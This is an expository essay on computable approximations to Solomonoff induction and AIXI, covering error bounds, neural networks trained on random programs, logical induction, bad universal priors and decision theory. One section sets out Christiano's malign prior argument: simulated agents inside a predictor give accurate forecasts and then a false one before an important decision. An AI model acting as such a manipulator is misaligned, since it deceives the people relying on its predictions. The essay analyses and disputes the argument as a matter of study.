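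We could still make the gambler look close by building a machine that imitates ordinary programs only after it has read a thousand 0s. The gambler then gets all but a 2^(−1,000) share of the weight, and the gap is tiny for any realistic amount of data. But this machine's programs can be a thousand bits longer than those of a standard machine. By Li and Teng's bounds, if two machines' description lengths differ by at most c bits, a predictor with gap η for one machine has an average excess error of order c + 4^c η when tested on the other's prior. Even for c = 10, the factor 4^c is about a million.

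Sterkenburg's claim is true, but only because he lets the machine depend on the method. Even then, nobody can calculate the gap exactly in general, and someone still has to justify the choice of machine.

A small gap also protects average performance much better than performance on any particular source. If nature draws the source at random from the prior that defines ξ, Li and Teng prove that ρ's expected total squared error exceeds ξ's by at most η ln 2. With a gap of a thousandth of a bit, this is about 0.0007. For a single source of weight w, their bound on ρ's error is about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w). With the same gap and w = 2^(−20), this comes to about 1,170, whereas the bound for ξ itself is about 14. (They add up the errors for both possible bits, so their totals are twice those in the earlier bound for M.)

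The difference comes from data with low probability under ξ. Suppose a deterministic source begins with a string to which ξ gives probability 2^(−20), and we replace the next 1,048 forecasts along that source's sequence with 50–50 guesses. Under ξ, the data begin with this string only about once in a million times, and each guess then loses at most one bit, so the gap is at most a thousandth of a bit. But if the data come from this source, the forecaster makes all 1,048 guesses, which add 524 to its squared error. Li and Teng show that for infinitely many sources, the worst damage grows in proportion to η/w.

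Their bound also implies that no computable predictor has a finite gap over an infinite sequence. If one did, its total error would be finite for every computable source, which Putnam's theorem rules out. A computable predictor can have a small gap only over a limited length of data.

### Networks trained on random programs

Li and Teng's analysis responds to attempts to train neural networks as universal predictors. In the main experiment of *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. To minimise its average log loss on this data, a network has to weigh the programs that could have produced the symbols so far. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, its predictions would converge on those of the mixture that generated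 the data.

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in a simple language with seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, change their contents, jump, or print. Each program could run for at most 1,000 steps, use 200 cells and print 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17, so the networks were learning a time-limited version of M. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they also examined sampling methods that favour some programs. One method produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that, without limits on time and length, the resulting prior is still universal if the sampling method is computable, can produce every program, and assigns zero probability to each individual infinite input.

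Grau-Moya and colleagues tested five network designs in three sizes. The designs included transformers, which current large language models use, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Each network trained for 500,000 rounds on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all. The researchers then measured each network's regret, its extra log loss compared with the true source, on 6,000 new sequences.

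The clearest result is on simpler data, where the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits. The optimal predictor for these sources is known. It is context tree weighting, which averages over all possible patterns of dependence. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it on sequences of the training length, which is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses as a Bayesian would. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed while the LSTMs still did well.

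Nobody can calculate M, so Grau-Moya and colleagues couldn't compare their networks with an exact optimum on the output of random programs. They instead used an upper limit on M's loss, based on the length of the generating program after removing redundant instructions. Every network had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. But the limit is loose, so beating it doesn't show how close the networks came to M. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have M's universality, and a trained network of fixed size can't have it because it is a computable predictor.

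Later work has mostly developed the theory. According to Li and Teng, a 2026 paper by Tim Genewein, Grau-Moya and others treats this kind of training as learning to compress data, and names imperfect training as an important open problem. Li and Teng's bounds address that problem and suggest why a network can score well on average but still fail badly on a rare kind of task. The bounds also suggest that taking a fixed share of the training data from the rare tasks that matter would help. If that share is a tenth, the term η/w in the bound becomes 10η, however rare the tasks were before. Li and Teng don't explain the transformers' failure on longer sequences, since their results for finite training data assume that training and test sequences have the same length. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026. They report using AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked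 and revised.

Others have looked for a preference for simplicity in networks that haven't been trained on random programs. In a 2025 study, Chris Mingard and colleagues gave networks random parameters and recorded which true-or-false functions they computed. Functions with short descriptions under a standard compression algorithm came up far more often. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to the comparison, because every computable predictor favours whatever is short in some code. The study identifies one such preference, and we still need to know which data it suits.

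### Logical induction

The approximations discussed so far are meant to predict data. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as a slow theorem-prover produces new proofs. It can give a probability to Fermat's last theorem before anyone has proved it, which M can't do.

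"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 1/2. Each trader follows a strategy that a program can generate in polynomial time. A series of daily prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market always priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could keep selling these shares and profit in the long run, because only about a tenth of the digits seem to be 7s. So unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents as n grows.

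Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this condition and prove that each price converges to a limit. The limiting prices are consistent with one another and with every theorem. To compare them with M, we add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on for the bits of an unknown sequence that the axioms don't constrain. The limiting prices give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability M gives it, so they dominate M, but M doesn't dominate them.

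A logical inductor gives positive limiting probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. In one such theory, bᵢ is 1 whenever program i halts with output 1, and 0 whenever it halts with output 0. A program can list these axioms by running all the programs and adding an axiom when one of them halts. But no program can print a sequence that satisfies them all, because some program i would compute the ith bit of that sequence and output the opposite. Even a machine that tosses coins has probability zero of printing such a sequence. M's total probability for the strings of length n that fit the axioms therefore shrinks to zero as n grows, while the logical inductor's stays above some positive number.

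This guarantee is stronger than M's, but it applies to the limiting prices, and no program can compute all of them. A forecaster who predicts the nth bit from the prices on day n is a computable predictor, so Putnam's theorem applies. The guarantees for prices on a given day cover only patterns that are quick to describe or compute. For example, if a polynomial-time program can decide whether each statement in a series is true, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches the right answer, often long before the theorem-prover reaches that statement.

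Even these guarantees give little indication of how soon the prices become good. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the convergence bounds as poor and call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently.

Some of the computing time is unavoidable, because no logical inductor can calculate its prices in polynomial time. For each n, let χₙ be the statement "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If a program could calculate the prices in polynomial time, a trader could use it to find out whether χₙ was true. The trader would buy a share for less than 50 cents if χₙ was true, and sell one for at least 50 cents if it was false. Either way the trader would gain at least 50 cents, and could repeat the trade with a later statement once the theorem-prover had proved or disproved this one. The trader's profits would then have no limit, which a logical inductor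 doesn't allow.

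## Which conclusions about ideal agents hold for real ones?

No computer can run AIXI or exact Solomonoff induction, yet people use both to argue about what real reasoners can do, will do or should do. One objection to all these arguments is that anything follows from an impossible assumption. In classical logic, anything does follow from a contradiction. If a statement A is both true and false, then "A or B" is true for any B, and since A is false, B must be true. Assuming that some program is a correct halting checker leads to a contradiction, so from that assumption we can prove both that computers will one day forecast everything and that they will never forecast anything.

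The objection fails for H1, the ordinary halting oracle, because we can prove in standard mathematics that this function exists. Claims about machines with H1 are therefore true or false in the same way as other mathematical claims. For example, a machine with H1 can calculate M to any accuracy, but it can't decide which machines with H1 halt. If everything followed from the existence of H1, we could also prove that it can decide this. The objection does succeed against stories about two deterministic players who each perfectly predict the other in Matching Pennies. That assumption is contradictory because it implies both that the first player always wins and that the second always does.

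Even where the oracle is consistent, there is a weaker worry that what is true of agents with an oracle may not be true of agents without one. For example, an agent with H1 never has to run an ordinary program to find out whether it will loop forever, but that doesn't help a programmer who has no oracle. We therefore have to look at how each argument gets from the ideal agent to real ones. Some arguments only compare the ideal with computable predictors. Others go from something the ideal can't do to the conclusion that weaker agents can't do it either, or from something it does to the prediction that capable real agents will do the same. A few use the oracle only for convenience, and a later proof can do without it.

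### Comparing the ideal with computable predictors

M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. The proof doesn't depend on running M or on its enormous range of hypotheses. Sterkenburg states the bound for any pool of predictors. If a Bayesian mixture gives one of them an initial weight w, the mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that predictor on any sequence. A weather service could give equal weights to 1,000 computer models and update the weights by Bayes' rule. Its total loss would never exceed that of the best model by more than 10 bits, whatever the weather did.

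A comment under the post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* applies the same reasoning to a cut-off version of Solomonoff induction. This version gives equal weight to all programs of exactly N bits and runs each for at most T steps. Short programs still count for more, because a program of K bits can be padded to N bits in 2^(N−K) ways, and the padded copies together have a share of 2^(−K), as in M. The cut-off version therefore loses at most about K bits more than any K-bit predictor that fits within both limits. The commenter prefers it for thinking about future AI systems because finite objects are easier to reason about.

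The claim to universality is the only conclusion that does not hold for real agents, because every computable cut-off of Solomonoff induction fails to predict some computable sequence. Neth's dilemma and Sterkenburg's criticism of approximations both start from that failure.

### What the ideal can't do

A limit on an ideal agent also applies to a weaker agent if the ideal agent can do everything the weaker one can. For example, no machine with H1 can decide which programs print forever. An ordinary program is a machine with H1 that never uses H1, so no ordinary program can decide this either.

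The condition can fail because the weaker agent has different information. Even with an oracle, no rule that uses only past tosses can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. Someone who watches the coin in the air may do better, because their options include rules that use what they see.

A conclusion about an ideal agent can also fail to hold for real ones because the limit comes from the ideal's own design. AIXI can't include another AIXI among its hypotheses because they are all ordinary programs. Real agents may still be able to model one another. A chess program, for example, can contain a complete copy of its opponent's program and run it if there is enough time. Yudkowsky's dialogue raises the similar question of whether an agent that uses Solomonoff induction could predict that dropping an anvil on its head would end its observations. Even if it couldn't,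 an agent with a different design might be able to.

Some limits hold for real agents for a different reason, which is that the same argument works for them. The machine D, which does the opposite of what an oracle predicts, has a counterpart among ordinary programs with deadlines. If a checker always answers within N steps, a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, all in slightly more than N steps. So no such checker is right about every program that runs a little longer than the checker does. The result about oracle machines doesn't imply this, so it needs its own proof.

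### Christiano's argument about manipulated predictions

"The ideal does X, so capable real agents will do X" is the least secure of these inferences. It also assumes that whatever makes the ideal do X is present in real agents. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior would give strange and possibly dangerous predictions if anyone used it for important decisions. His argument is a good test of the inference because it depends on the fact that M does not weight programs by running time.

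Suppose someone uses M to predict the data from a camera. One hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe, finds the camera and prints what it records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to specify where in the universe the camera is. Another short program simulates a different universe, where intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants work out that their behaviour affects what the program prints, and therefore M. They simulate worlds where people use M, print accurate camera data for a long time, and then print something false just before an important decision. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, reduces the argument to three claims: many programs contain agents with preferences, those agents will try to influence the prior, and they will succeed.

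Whether the manipulators succeed depends on the lengths of the two descriptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that both universes have the same 400-bit physics, and that describing our starting conditions and the camera's location takes another 300 bits. If the other universe's starting conditions take 100 bits and the location of its simulation takes 190, the manipulators' program is 10 bits shorter and has about a thousand times the weight. The manipulators might have this advantage because they care only about decision-makers, so they only have to pick out the camera from places where someone is making a decision. The direct description has to pick it out from everywhere in the universe, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust.

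M's error bound doesn't rule out this manipulation. If the true program is 700 bits long and involves no randomness, the bound allows up to 700 bad predictions, and a manipulator may need only one. A program drops out once it prints something false, but Dai points out that the other civilisation could run many simulations that depart from the truth at different moments, so others would remain. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* answers that moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. M should therefore eventually learn to ignore the manipulators, but this could take many years.

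The argument is contested even for exact M. One critic objects that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see what their program prints. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain event happens, there is an equally long one that prints a 0, so the inhabitants don't know which action would send the message they want. Christiano answers that they could work out the simplest ways of reading data from their universe and send messages through all of them.

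### Whether the argument applies to computers

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that nobody inside a program in M can calculate M or simulate anyone who does, because the programs in M are ordinary programs. The inhabitants can simulate people who use a computable substitute, but then the malign prior argument has to show that they can influence the substitute rather than M.

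The inhabitants of a simulated universe may have little influence on a practical predictor, because it would probably favour fast programs. Under the prior S, which divides each program's weight by its running time, a 1,000-bit program that needs 2⁴⁰⁰ steps to simulate a universe gets the same weight as a 1,400-bit program that finishes in one step. nostalgebraist concludes that the inhabitants can't influence a speed-weighted prior, though they can reason about it, and that they can't reason well enough about the Solomonoff prior M, which they can influence.

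Delay is also a problem. The inhabitants' universe contains a computer that simulates ours, where a predictor runs many programs, including the one that simulates the inhabitants. Each level spends time simulating distant galaxies and other irrelevant details, so the innermost copy falls further behind. The inhabitants have already sent their message by the time the simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads it.

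A commenter replies that influencing a process doesn't require simulating it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of competence the officials look for without simulating the government. The commenter also defends the idealisation, arguing that theorists often study an exact case first and then correct for the most important differences, and that the inhabitants would presumably try to approximate M well.

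nostalgebraist's answer distinguishes two ways in which an approximation can behave as its error shrinks. Sometimes the results approach those of the exact case. Sometimes an arbitrarily small error changes the result completely, which mathematicians call a singular perturbation. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 is a simple case. When ε is 0, the only solution is x = 1. When ε is 0.01, there is a solution near 1 and another near −101, and as ε shrinks the second one moves further away instead of merging with the first. Someone who studied only the exact case would not know that it existed.

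nostalgebraist suspects that the argument about M is singular too. If the inhabitants had M itself, their model of the predictor would match the real one. If they have an approximation, the programs inside it contain a coarser approximation, the programs inside that one contain a coarser one still, and the outcome depends on the whole series. The commenter doubts that this matters much, since a chess program can play well while assuming that its opponent's distant moves are random. A reflective oracle would let the levels match, but another reader thinks it might turn the message into random noise, as it does for a machine that tries to do the opposite of its own prediction. The commenter responds that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages are consistent with the loop, the oracle still narrows the choice by 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion has a formal model that would decide the matter.

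Penalising slow programs may not solve the problem either. A reader of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* notes that our universe is extremely slow to simulate, so a time limit would usually exclude the true hypothesis along with the manipulators. The predictor would then have to rely on faster programs that happen to work, and some of those might be reasoners with their own goals. This worry applies to real systems, but it is about which programs a search for fast ones would find and doesn't depend on the story about other universes.

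The post lists what the original argument requires. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life early, have a lot of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. The people those beings want to influence also have to be able to reason about them. The post offers a guess that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to doubt that acting on exact M's predictions would be safe, but it doesn't yet give a reason to expect the same failure in a predictor that runs on a computer.

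### When AIXI has a bad universal machine

Claims about what AIXI does are often incomplete, because its behaviour depends on the universal machine that sets its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a machine that makes every action equally good. Suppose AIXI lives for m steps and chooses 0 or 1 at each. The machine first reads m random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then imitates an ordinary universal machine, but reverses AIXI's action at step t whenever the tth bit is 1. It is still universal, because m zeros at the start leave every action unchanged. But each action AIXI chooses is equally likely to reach the environment as a 0 or as a 1. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

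The machine's preamble is as long as AIXI's lifetime, and the tie no longer holds if that lifetime is extended. Solomonoff induction has a similar weakness on short data. If the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the error bound allows 1,000 mistakes, so it does not guarantee that any of the first 1,000 predictions is correct.

Leike describes another construction, the dogmatic prior, whose effects can last forever. It can be built for any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. In that case, the prior gives 1 per cent of the weight to AIXI's usual mixture of environments and 99 per cent to an environment that behaves like that mixture while the agent does nothing, but never gives reward again once the agent does anything else. The prior is still universal because every environment in the usual mixture keeps a positive weight. If total reward is scaled between 0 and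 1, any action other than doing nothing has an expected value of at most 0.01, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. While it does nothing, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so its observations can't reduce the 99 per cent.

More data would correct a predictor with an odd prior, but AIXI's data depend on its own actions. If its prior wrongly predicts that an action will be disastrous, AIXI may avoid the action and never learn otherwise. An agent that sometimes took the action by mistake would discover that it was harmless. This is another limit of the ideal agent that weaker agents need not share.

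Capable real agents will be paralysed only if they have priors of this kind, so we can't conclude that they will be. But the danger doesn't depend on an oracle. The arithmetic is the same if we replace AIXI's usual mixture with a computable one, so a computable Bayesian agent can also falsely expect harm forever because it avoids the only test that would prove it wrong. Leike also constructs a prior that stops AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, from acting at all. AIXItl chooses a policy by searching for proofs about how well policies perform, and under this prior it can't find the proofs it needs.

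These results also weaken the case for treating AIXI as a standard. Its remaining claim to optimality was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike proves that every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Thompson sampling gives a more useful result. The agent draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. With the dogmatic prior, the agent sooner or later draws from the 1 per cent, does something, and finds out whether the rewards stop. Leike proves that the agent's expected value approaches that of the best policy, even when the environment is random. The theorem requires only a countable list of environments that includes the true one, so it also applies to lists that a computer can use. Exploration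 is still unsafe, because if the rewards do stop, the agent can't get them back. Leike's bound on the total reward the agent gives up applies only to environments that allow recovery from mistakes.

### A decision theory that loses its oracle

Theorists sometimes use an oracle to simplify a first proof and then find a way to do without the oracle. One example comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Roughly, an agent following this theory chooses as if it were setting its program's output everywhere the program runs, including in other people's predictions.

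A discussion on the web forum LessWrong applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second, closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent can take the closed box or both boxes. In the model, the world is a program U that runs the agent's program A once to fill the boxes and again to determine what the agent takes. U pays $1,000,000 if A takes only the closed box and $1,000 if A takes both.

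The agent knows both programs and could look for proofs of the form "if A does this, U pays that". But a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent is going to take both boxes, "if A takes one box, U pays nothing" is trivially true. An agent that found a proof of this statement too early would take both boxes, which would make the misleading statement true.

The version with an oracle prevents this. The agent uses a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only truths, and asks a halting oracle whether the system proves that A will not take some action. If it does, the agent immediately takes that action, which forum members call playing chicken with the universe. Taking the action would make the theorem false, so a sound system can't prove such a theorem. It also can't prove the misleading conditional that if A takes one box, it gets nothing. The system can prove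 from U's text that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and the two results together would prove that A doesn't take one box. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box.

The agent asks the halting oracle only whether an ordinary search for proofs will succeed. That search doesn't call the oracle, so one reader's objection that a halting oracle can't answer questions about programs that call it doesn't apply. The statements in those proofs do mention the oracle, but the proof system needs to assume very little about it, perhaps only that it always gives the same answer to the same question. Another exchange led to a correction, because the proof had assumed that the system was consistent but needed it to be sound.

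A bounded version needs no oracle. The agent first searches for proofs of conditionals until it has one for each action, the longest of which has length L. It then checks all proofs of up to 10^L symbols. If one proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest proved payoff. If the first search had found a misleading conditional, combining its proof with the short proof of the correct payoff would give a proof, only slightly longer than L, that the agent doesn't take the action. The second search would find that proof or another like it, and the agent would do what the system had proved it would not do. This can't happen, because the system is sound.

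The agent again takes one box. Every search is finite as long as each action has a provable payoff; otherwise, the first search never ends. The bounded version shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on an uncomputable ability, but it isn't a practical agent, because no physical computer could finish checking the proofs if L is 100.

The oracle could be removed because it was enough to know that no proof existed up to a certain length. M has no such length limit, because a prediction can depend on whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print the data, however long that takes. Putnam's theorem shows that no computable replacement for M keeps the whole guarantee.

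### Poe, Shannon and the sorted list

Yudkowsky defends the assumption of unlimited computation on other grounds. He thinks if we can state a program that would solve a problem on an unlimited computer, we have stopped being confused about what the problem is. His example is Edgar Allan Poe's essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that toured in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Poe argued that each step in an algebraic calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but that no particular move follows from a chess position, so a machine couldn't play. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he hadn't considered that a machine could examine many possible moves and choose among them.

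Shannon's 1950 method for perfect chess examines every possible variation. He estimated there were about 10¹²⁰, which would take a machine that checked one every microsecond more than 10⁹⁰ years. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion only in 1997, after programmers had found ways to ignore most of the variations. But Yudkowsky thinks Shannon already understood the problem and Poe did not.

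Some readers rejected the comparison because the tree of chess games is finite. Yudkowsky's hypercomputer, an ideal machine that can run any finite computation instantly, could therefore play perfect chess, but it couldn't calculate M exactly. Shannon also described a shorter search that judged positions a few moves ahead. One reader pointed out that even a mechanical computer like the one Charles Babbage designed could have played this way and beaten some beginners, which would have refuted Poe in practice. A version of Solomonoff induction cut off just as directly is either too small to be useful or too slow to run, even with all the matter in the universe. Another reader disagreed, citing an online encyclopedia of number sequences as a small but useful version of the same idea.

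One reader offered sorting as a counterexample to the claim about understanding. We can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is correct. For 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, while merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then combines them, needs at most 69 comparisons. Someone who knows only the exhaustive method knows what a sorted list is, but hasn't learned that sorted halves can be combined. Another reader replied that this person still understands more than someone who doesn't know what sorting means.

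Each reader is right about a different kind of understanding. A solution that assumes an unlimited computer specifies a task precisely, but it may not suggest an efficient way to do it. We can also understand some tasks without such a solution. For example, we understand what it means to find the highest value of a bounded function on an infinite domain, if it has one, although no general procedure finds it.

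By this standard, Solomonoff's work made progress, because it turned "predict well whatever the pattern" into a definition that people can prove theorems about. But the definition doesn't specify which universal machine to use, and Leike and Hutter's results show that an agent's behaviour can depend entirely on that choice. Shannon's description of perfect chess has no comparable gap, because the rules of chess determine the value of every position.

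### Ideals nobody can reach

Philosophers have a similar dispute about rational belief. Many theories require a reasoner to have coherent probabilities and to recognise every logical consequence of what it believes. Critics reply that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr defends the study of such ideals. She distinguishes the question of what pure rationality consists in, setting human limits aside, from that of which norms most people can satisfy most of the time. The two kinds of evaluation have different purposes, so a theory can answer one question well without answering the other.

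This defence works when we use M as a standard of comparison. We can say that a forecaster who missed a computable pattern did worse than M without blaming the forecaster for having no oracle. But it doesn't follow that a forecaster should try to be more like M.

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained why in their theory of the second best. If one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse. Suppose a monopoly runs a polluting factory, and the government can't tax the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would meet one condition for an efficient market, but the competing firms might produce more, and the harm from the extra pollution could outweigh the benefit of lower prices.

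A real reasoner can increase its error by copying an ideal reasoner's confidence without having its accuracy. An ideal reasoner is certain of every mathematical truth and is never wrong about one. Suppose a mathematician has opinions on 100 unproved statements, and 90 of the opinions are correct. If the mathematician gives each opinion a probability of 0.9, the total squared error is 9. Being certain of all 100 would raise the error to 10. Under log loss, a single mistake made with certainty makes the total loss infinite.

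Moving closer to an ideal can help even an agent that doesn't reach it. Someone who pays 90 cents for a $1 bet on rain and 90 cents for a $1 bet on no rain is certain to lose 80 cents. If they pay only 60 cents for each bet, their beliefs are still incoherent, but the certain loss falls to 20 cents. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that becoming more coherent brings benefits of this kind if we measure the distance from coherence in the right way. Because moving closer to an ideal can also do harm, we have to show that a particular change helps.

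Copying AIXI's approach to experiments can do harm. AIXI takes a risk only when its own prior makes the risk worth taking, which is the right policy if the prior is good. A designer who copies this caution but can supply only a crude prior may build an agent that does nothing forever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling takes risks that AIXI would avoid, and in an environment that allows recovery from mistakes, it can learn that its prior overestimated the danger.
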